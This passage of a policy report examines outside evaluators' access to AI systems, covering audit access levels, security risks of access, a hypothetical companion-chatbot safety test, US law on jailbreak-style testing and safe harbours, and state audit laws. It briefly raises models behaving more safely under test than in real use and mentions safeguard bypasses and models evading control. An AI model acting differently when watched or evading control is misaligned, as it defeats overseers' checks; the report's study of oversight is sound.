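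Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and hoped for the rest in 2027 if investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resemble AAL-2 in their length and use of interviews, although METR examined one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

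For enforcement, the useful part of this scheme is its statement of what each level can't detect. If an AAL-1 audit finds nothing wrong, a regulator should not treat that as evidence that the company hid nothing, because an audit at that level could not have detected concealment.

### What a deployed product adds

Both schemes start from frontier developers. The Access Levels include system instructions and filters but not usage logs or user complaints, and someone investigating a product already on the market needs both.

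*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, lists what a product holds beyond its model: the instructions in force at the time of the incident, logs of inputs and outputs, the documents the system looks things up in, and a trace of every tool an agent used. If a customer complains that a shopping agent bought the wrong ticket, the trace shows what the agent ordered, even if it told the customer something else. The business that deploys a model typically has all of this but not the weights. A hospital group that deploys a model could therefore give an evaluator most of what an investigation needs, even if the developer refused to cooperate. An outside regulator who arrives after the incident typically starts with only inputs and outputs.

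The evaluator also needs a dated version history of the product. Someone who found a fault in February needs to know if the company changed the system instructions in March, because the change may have removed the fault.

Complaints and incident reports reveal harms that test designers didn't think of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, while internal teams have the deepest technical access, so no group sees everything. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a proposal to pool individual users' reports and use them to evaluate systems after release. This works better for harms that people notice, such as a frightening chatbot answer, than for harms they may never learn about, such as software rejecting their job application.

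Raw counts of complaints can also mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with self-driving cars, whose makers must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator. A company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. A study of Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because it had the distance they had driven without a human at the wheel, 7.14 million miles. Such figures usually come from the operator. To interpret the number of complaints about a chatbot, an evaluator likewise needs the number of conversations, which usually only the company can supply.

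Finally, the evaluator needs to know that test accounts get the same product as other accounts. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the company doesn't recognise the evaluator's account and give it a newer model or a stricter filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures (output patterns that differ from model to model) to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. A simpler check is to repeat some tests from accounts that the company doesn't know belong to the evaluator.

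### The security objection

Each person given access adds to the risk that secrets will leak, and some leaks are permanent. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where Meta could not take them back. If the same happened to a model that can plan cyberattacks, the leak might do more damage than the audit could have prevented.

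*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper supported by Google, gives the most detailed account of these risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how far each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks combinations judged not applicable.

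| Access to | Model theft | Copying of methods | Tampering | Safety bypass | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
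| Configuration, including system instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and surrounding software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

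Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model carries the most risk, and that queries and evaluation results carry the least overall. They rate queries "high" only for safety bypass, a risk that companies already accept when they sell accounts to strangers. They never rate system instructions above "medium", which weakens any claim that a company can't safely show them to a vetted evaluator.

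The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and companies have disclosed too few incidents to check them against. The matrix also concentrates on the company's assets. It has no row for users' conversations, which would be the most sensitive records for many deployed products, and no column for harm to users' privacy.

Several safeguards let an evaluator study something without taking it away:

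- **Research interfaces.** The evaluator sends a program to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the result. The weights never leave. The company can also supply a mock model on which the evaluator develops the test before running it on the real one. Casper and colleagues warn that some results would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to a particular request and have somebody rule on it.
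- **Supervised review on site.** Evaluators read documents or examine the model in a room, and on devices, that the company controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who work this way in nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.
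- **Secure computing environments.** Special hardware seals off a calculation, so that the evaluator can't copy the model and the company can't see the test questions. The second half matters because a company that knew the questions could prepare for them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that they had used it only on small systems outside commercial use.
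- **Limits on copying and on time.** Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports, logs of each session, and logins that expire automatically when the work ends.
- **Confidentiality terms.** Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report breaches, and can make them liable for leaks.

The same methods can protect users. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot gave a certain kind of advice can run a counting program on the company's servers and take away only the totals.

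Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by arguing that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a developer's own employees pose. Employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. The RUSI paper mentions a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access. It also acknowledged some trade-offs and a gap between what is feasible and what anyone has built.

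The reply is strong where evaluators work on the company's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic. LLaMA leaked because Meta handed out copies, which a research interface would have avoided. The reply is weaker in other cases. Evaluators add to the risk that employees already pose. A small evaluation group may have poorer security than the company it examines, and the theft of one of METR's access keys shows that attackers have noticed such groups. A small deployer may lack both a research interface and the money to build one. So the objection justifies conditions on how evaluators see the most sensitive material, and sometimes a refusal to let them change a live model, but not a refusal to show them anything beyond the public product.

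### An example: a companion chatbot and a suicidal teenager

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner and remembers earlier conversations. An evaluator wants to know whether the chatbot responds safely when a teenager says they want to die.

The evaluator first needs accounts that the company has marked as belonging to teenagers, because the product may use different instructions and filters for them. The company should create these accounts, because otherwise an adult tester would have to lie about their age and might still get the adult settings. Clinicians can write the test cases and decide in advance what counts as a safe reply. No real teenager needs to take part, because testers or a program can play the user, a method that Cen and Alur call a "sock puppet audit".

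The accounts need memory and must allow long conversations. A chatbot that answers a first message well may respond differently after three weeks of affectionate talk, so the company should either let the evaluator test for that long or let them load a prepared history. The testers should also vary how explicit the teenager's messages are, since ChatGPT Health offered crisis messages less often when a patient described a method. If the product alerts a parent, the test accounts should send those alerts to a dummy address and otherwise work the same way.

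The evaluator next needs the system instructions, a description of the crisis filter and a dated list of changes, with notice of any change during the test. With these, the evaluator can say which version failed and perhaps why. An instruction to keep the user talking, for example, could conflict with sending a teenager to get help.

The hardest part is comparing the test results with real use. Conversations with suicidal teenagers are extremely private, but the evaluator can learn a good deal without reading any. A program on the company's servers could count the teenagers' conversations, how many of them mention suicide, and how many of those led to a crisis message. The evaluator would receive the totals, with very small numbers left out so that nobody could identify a child. If the totals looked very different from the test results, there would be a case for letting a clinician read a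 small sample, with names removed, in a supervised room.

The evaluator doesn't need weights, activations or training data for this. Nor does it need a version without safeguards, which would show what happens if the filter breaks but isn't the version teenagers use. If the chatbot's replies were much safer in the test than in the sample of real conversations, Apollo's argument would begin to apply, and the evaluator should get the model's written reasoning and possibly its activations. Until then, the evaluator needs less access to the model than AL1 provides, but also needs user records that none of the three levels includes.

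"Reasonable" access would then depend on the question. The company could fairly refuse to hand over weights or let raw conversations leave its servers, but it would have no good reason to withhold the teenage accounts, the instructions, the list of changes or the totals. If it thought one of these exposed too much, it would have to offer another way to answer the same question, and someone outside the company would have to settle any dispute quickly enough for the test to go ahead.

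A duty that bound only the company selling the chatbot might still fail. If that company licenses its model from a developer who also runs the crisis filter, the developer may hold the only record of when the filter worked.

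## May outsiders test a deployed system without the company's permission?

In the United States, someone who opens an ordinary chatbot account and asks difficult questions is probably not committing a crime. But they may well be breaking a contract, and the company can close their account without going to court.

### Account bans and broken contracts

AI companies' usage policies forbid much of what a safety tester needs to do, such as trying to make a model produce hate speech or bypass its safeguards. The terms of service make those rules contractually binding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds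 soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the tester's credit card and email address. Academics who lose an account also can't continue their other projects that depend on it.

A company can also sue, as LinkedIn did to hiQ Labs, a firm that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court thought the hacking law probably did not apply, but later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because people working for it had created false profiles. Testers who invent job applicants may need false profiles too. But hiQ was running a business on the data, whereas a researcher who sends a few hundred prompts causes little loss that a company could claim for. Longpre and colleagues cite no lawsuit by an AI company against a tester. Their closest example is OpenAI's claim, in its defence against the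 *New York Times*' copyright suit, that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

### The hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also lets companies sue for losses. If breaking the terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access, companies could use those terms to decide which uses of their systems are crimes.

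In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers asked a court whether they could create fictitious employers and job-seekers on hiring websites, against the sites' terms, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In March 2020 a federal trial judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

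Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and only his purpose was improper. Under the ruling, users exceed their access when they enter files or areas that are off limits to them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits, or whether a contract can too.

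A customer who asks a chatbot for medical advice 960 times is not bypassing a barrier to access. A judge might, however, regard a prompt designed to defeat a filter as a way past a barrier, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis of such attacks is complex. A tester who comes back after a ban also takes a risk. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to use Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter and a technical block.

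Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines this research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it does not cover testing whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Outside testers do have some further protection, because under the policy breaking terms of service, or opening fictional accounts on hiring sites, is not enough for a charge. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

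### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI, and supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, nevertheless advised against an exemption, and the Librarian adopted her advice in full in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*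 (2024).

Her reasons are better news for testers than the refusal was. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), she examined three barriers that researchers had described and concluded that section 1201 did not appear to cover any of them:

- **Accounts.** Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even when the user has no permission. A researcher who opened a new account in breach of the terms would therefore be outside section 1201. One who hacked the login system might not be.
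- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who spaces out requests is complying with the cap.
- **Safeguards.** A filter does not control access in the legal sense, because users need no password or key to get past it and an almost infinite variety of prompts will do. Nor did jailbreak prompts, which talk a model out of its restrictions, seem to count as circumvention.

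Testers did not get the exemption, but they did get an official opinion that they had less need of it. That opinion does not bind courts. Perlmutter also called parts of the evidence thin and said she was not approving of people who opened accounts in order to break the terms.

She thought the obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped Midjourney from suspending Southen. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem.

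Perlmutter invited AI researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work. That round is now under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets deadlines of 24 August 2026 for petitions and 7 December for supporters' first evidence. The Office has sorted the requests into ten classes, so researchers whose work falls outside all ten will have to wait another three years. It intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. The protection for security research should therefore last until October 2030.

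### What the companies' policies say

Longpre and colleagues compared the public policies of seven companies in early 2024. They checked, among other things, whether each company protected researchers from legal action, explained how it enforced its rules, gave users reasons for enforcement and let them appeal. They graded most answers as full, partial or absent.

| Company | Protection from legal action | Explains enforcement | Gives reasons | Allows appeals |
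|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security research only; company decides what is good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but allows stress tests if testers report harmful outputs | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only; company decides what is good faith | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
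| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its promise after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, who still found it unclear which activities the promise covered.

They also knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of policies, because nobody else can check it. Their account of how the terms discourage research comes from informal conversations with colleagues, which, as they point out, left out people who had already given up on testing. The effect could therefore be larger than they found, but their method can't measure its size.

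Protection for outside testers still centres on security research. In January 2026 CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. In the policy, Anthropic asked researchers to do no more than was needed to prove the flaw, and not to disclose it without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI chose outside testers through an application process and commissioned their work, which for some came to as little as five to ten hours a year. In June 2026 OpenAI used its security page to invite anyone to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", a description that would not easily cover research into whether a chatbot underestimates women's pain.

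### Two promises a company can make

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two separate commitments. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue over good-faith testing. The company treats the testing as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA and waives any terms that forbid it. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company promises not to penalise the tester's account, to offer an appeal if it restricts the account by mistake, and to restore the account if the research was in good faith.

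With only the legal promise, a tester could find the account closed halfway through a study. With only the technical one, the account would stay open but the company could still sue. (Some bills use "safe harbour" for something else, the protection of companies that pass an evaluation.)

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. For the technical promise, they suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of access. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as a go-between for research on its social media data. A company unwilling to share decisions about which researchers to approve could instead let researchers register their projects in advance and send disputed suspensions to an independent reviewer, who would decide within about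 30 days.

All of this was voluntary. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in their memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. The three asked Congress to act. Legislation could also protect testers from criminal liability, which a company has no power to do. For example, a tester who checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does.

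### What happens to a flaw once someone finds it

Protecting testers from lawsuits is of limited use if their reports sit unread in a general inbox. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that borrows from the way software companies handle security reports. Testers would fill in a standard form that names the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimates its severity. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, including bias and dangerous advice, and would give the people who report them a safe harbour.

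They also want a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. Software companies have long needed something similar for shared components. The case is at least as strong for AI, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it. A tester who finds such a flaw in a hospital's chatbot may not know which other hospitals to warn.

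The form would also be useful to a regulator. A dated report that names the version and gives the exact prompts shows what the company was told and when, provided somebody keeps proof of delivery.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt, on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, takes no legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party sues. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the promise covers tests of behaviour specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways round safety measures. A separate, older safe harbour covers research on conventional security flaws, and a company can adopt either or both. The company can't decide alone what counts as good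 faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

These terms address much of what Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024, but they leave two gaps. HackerOne lists no promise to keep a tester's account open, so this is mainly a legal safe harbour. It also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital group adopted it for a chatbot built on another developer's model, that developer could still object to the test.

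It is also unclear which companies have adopted the AI safe harbour. In its announcement, HackerOne named Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the UK Ministry of Defence among its customers, but did not name any adopters. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page. New programmes get the older safe harbour by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment at the launch.

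### Would bad actors hide behind it?

The main objection is that someone who wants a chatbot's help to build a weapon could claim to be doing research. Klyman and colleagues reply that the testing adds no safety risk, because hostile states will look for the flaws anyway and the protection covers only people who follow strict rules.

The rules attached to the legal promise are the main safeguard against its misuse. Testers must stay within the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly and avoid other people's data. If they find such data by accident, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court can check afterwards whether they followed these rules, and someone who used a chatbot to plan a crime won't have reported it to the company. The promise would also give that person almost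 nothing, because they are unlikely to have been worried about a breach-of-contract suit.

The technical promise is harder to defend so broadly. Suspending an account can stop someone before they get a dangerous answer, but a review months later would come too late. If companies hesitate to suspend anyone who claims to be a researcher, an attacker gains time. Registration reduces this risk a good deal. Under Longpre and colleagues' scheme, the researcher gives a name, an institution, the sensitive topics and a timetable. The company can still suspend any unregistered account as before, and can suspend a registered one if it still has concerns and explains them to the institution. A stolen login or a dishonest member of a respected laboratory could still cause harm, so the claim of "no additional risk" goes too far. Longpre and colleagues themselves wrote that the trade-off needs more empirical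 study. For the few subjects where a single answer could do great damage, such as biological weapons, a company would have good reason to require prior approval.

Registration has drawbacks for honest testers too. An artist like Southen may have no institution to vouch for him. A company that knows which accounts belong to researchers could also give them a more careful version of the product. To avoid this, a university could hold the register and confirm a name only after the company had flagged an account.

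The 90-day wait also suits some flaws better than others. Attackers can exploit a security hole as soon as they read about it, so secrecy protects users while the company repairs it. But if a chatbot tells people with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait a day or two before seeing a doctor, publishing the flaw protects them. A safe harbour for everyday harms like this one would need a much shorter wait, or none.

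### What a safe harbour can't provide

With both promises in place, the Mount Sinai researchers could repeat their 960 prompts on ChatGPT Health without worrying about a ban or a lawsuit, but they would still see only what any customer sees. They would need a separate right of access to get the system instructions, the history of changes or figures on real users. European law gives some researchers a similar right to data from large online platforms.

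A safe harbour does even less for people who can't get an account. If a vendor sells its CV-screening software only to employers, a rejected applicant can't log in to test it, even if the vendor promises never to sue or suspend testers.

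## What do US states require?

No state law on frontier AI gives an uninvited researcher a right of access. From 2028, Illinois will make the largest developers open their records to outside auditors that the developers choose and hire. A stalled Massachusetts bill would go further and have outsiders assess the models themselves, but the legislature must pass it by 5 January 2027. California and New York mostly require companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risks. New York City has enforced a law on audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

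| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts bill S.3228, model evaluations | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates |
| Who evaluates | An auditor the developer hires | One or more evaluators the developer hires | Nobody has to | An independent auditor, whom the employer or the tool's vendor hires |
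| Access owed | All materials reasonably necessary | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to questions | None | None specified |
| Who receives the findings | The public and two state offices, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public learns how far outside evaluators took part | The public, as a summary |
| If the company refuses | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No fine that clearly applies | Nothing to refuse | A fine of up to $500, then up to $1,500 |
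| If the result is bad | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Not applicable | Nothing automatic |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the duty to commission audits starts on 1 January 2028. A company that first becomes covered after that date has 90 days to comply.

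The computing power used for fine-tuning and other later training counts toward the threshold, along with that used for the original run. A hospital group that deploys a frontier model has no duty under the Act, and neither does a developer whose model is highly capable but was trained with computing power below the threshold.

Illinois doesn't license auditors. The developer must find one with demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

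The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can impose security rules, such as a ban on copying or taking notes, or a requirement to read documents on its premises. Massachusetts would require such rules to be "reasonable", but the Illinois Act doesn't include that word. An auditor who couldn't take notes would struggle to write the detailed report the Act requires, and the Act has no procedure for resolving disputes over these rules.

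The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the audit's methods, what the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

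The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can ask the developer for the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, because they exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get one. Letting developers redact the state's copy is a serious weakness, because a regulator who can read what the public copy leaves out is one of the main things a mandate could add to voluntary access.

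A developer without an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. But the shallowest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so a company would save little by skipping it and would attract considerable attention.

The Act allows a fine when a developer fails to follow its own frontier AI framework, but an adverse audit finding does not trigger a penalty by itself. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and an auditor's description of the failure would give the attorney general a starting point.

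### A company's own rules as the standard

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a certain level. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the test, compared the score with the threshold and added the safeguards. If the threshold was far too high or the test far too easy, the developer can still pass. The Act lists the subjects a framework has to address, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

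Such an audit would still catch a company that ignored its own published policy. Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

Everyday harms fall outside the framework. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If ChatGPT Health told thousands of people with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait at home, an Illinois auditor would have no reason to mention it.

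### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The Illinois law's main addition is an audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a significant step beyond the two earlier laws.

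SB 53 mentions outside evaluators only briefly. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. New York's requirements are similar. A company could satisfy the reporting duty by truthfully stating that no third party had tested its new model.

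According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement and narrowed the bill in other ways to address opponents' concerns. Illinois has now enacted an independent audit requirement that starts in 2028.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check their claims. This is reasonable when nobody knows which practices work. But the approach depends on those checks, and the paper also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation.

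### Preparing for auditors

Two California laws of 2026 start to build that system without requiring any company to use it. The Transparency Coalition, which gave evidence in favour of audit legislation, explains that SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. (An earlier text of SB 813 would also have given legal protection to companies that an IVO had certified.)

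Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Connecticut has opted for a pilot.

There is a good case for this order, because if a state requires audits before it knows who can do them, companies may hire whoever is cheapest. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. But a register doesn't give auditors access, and companies can still turn them away. A ban on unregistered audits also needs a narrow definition of "audit", or it could deter the academics and journalists who test products without an invitation.

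### Massachusetts: evaluating the models

The Massachusetts proposal is Section 164 of *Senate No. 3228*, a long economic development bill. It would require an annual compliance audit, copying the Illinois audit requirement almost word for word. It would separately require developers to have outsiders evaluate their models for each category of catastrophic risk.

The evaluators would judge the danger for themselves, considering what the models can do, how somebody might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. They would also assess whether the models can automate AI research. In the biological weapons test example, an evaluator could report that the company's threshold was too high, a question an Illinois auditor has no duty to consider.

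In Massachusetts, the developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The evaluators would review the report's rigour, judge whether its redactions were appropriate and state whether they disagreed with any of its claims. METR now does similar reviews at Anthropic by agreement. Under the Massachusetts requirements, the company could not end the reviews after a critical one, but it could hire a different evaluator for the next.

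The bill would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable frontier models and its documents, and would require the developer to give reasonable answers to their relevant questions. It doesn't define access to a model, so a developer could offer a query interface and argue that this was enough.

The evaluator would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, and the developer would have to link to it. Redactions could cover only the same subjects as in Illinois.

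An evaluation at least every 120 days, or at least three a year, is a demanding timetable. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks and covered one question, so work of that depth would fill nearly two-thirds of each cycle. Dividing the subjects among several evaluators would help if there were enough qualified evaluators.

The Massachusetts bill also has a drafting problem. Its penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, but not a failure to commission an evaluation. Illinois, by contrast, expressly fines a developer that fails to have an audit. The omission may not matter for Massachusetts's annual audit, because the developer has to publish the audit report and can be fined if it doesn't. The evaluation is different because the evaluator publishes it, so a developer that never hired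 an evaluator could argue that the only thing it failed to publish was a link. The attorney general could try to fix this by regulation, but it would be safer for legislators to amend the bill.

### The dispute over the Massachusetts bill

Anthropic has called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists two AI safety organisations, Encode and Secure AI Project, as supporters too. OpenAI opposes the bill, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagrees with Anthropic about it.

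Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He says the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI argues that these evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. It wants states to follow Illinois because differing rules cause confusion.

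The comparison with cars describes the workload fairly. The argument about delay is weaker, because Section 164 doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation. The evaluations follow a calendar, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The evaluations might still slow a company down by occupying the staff who prepare releases. As for confusion, the two states' audit clauses barely differ. Their deadlines for reporting safety incidents do differ, but Massachusetts is more lenient, allowing 15 days where Illinois allows 72 hours.

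Anthropic also has its own interest in supporting the bill. It already has METR researchers working inside the company, so the bill would probably change less for it than for a rival that has never let evaluators in. NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees gave nearly $10,000 to the Speaker of the Massachusetts House in August, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House's budget committee and is one of the six legislators negotiating the bill. The donations came from employees and are not evidence that money affected the talks.

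The Massachusetts House passed its bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July with no provisions on frontier AI, and the Senate passed a version that includes them on 24 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators, including Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the AI provisions, have had both bills since 30 July. Formal business used to end in July, but new rules let legislators vote on negotiated bills after that (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

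In early December the talks were still stuck. Michlewitz said legislators might not finish all twelve bills under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. If the chambers don't agree and vote by 5 January, the bill dies and would have to be reintroduced in the new session. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that added the audits and evaluations, has them start on 1 January 2027, but the bill may not pass until after that date.

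### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software already in use. An employer that relies heavily on software to score or select candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

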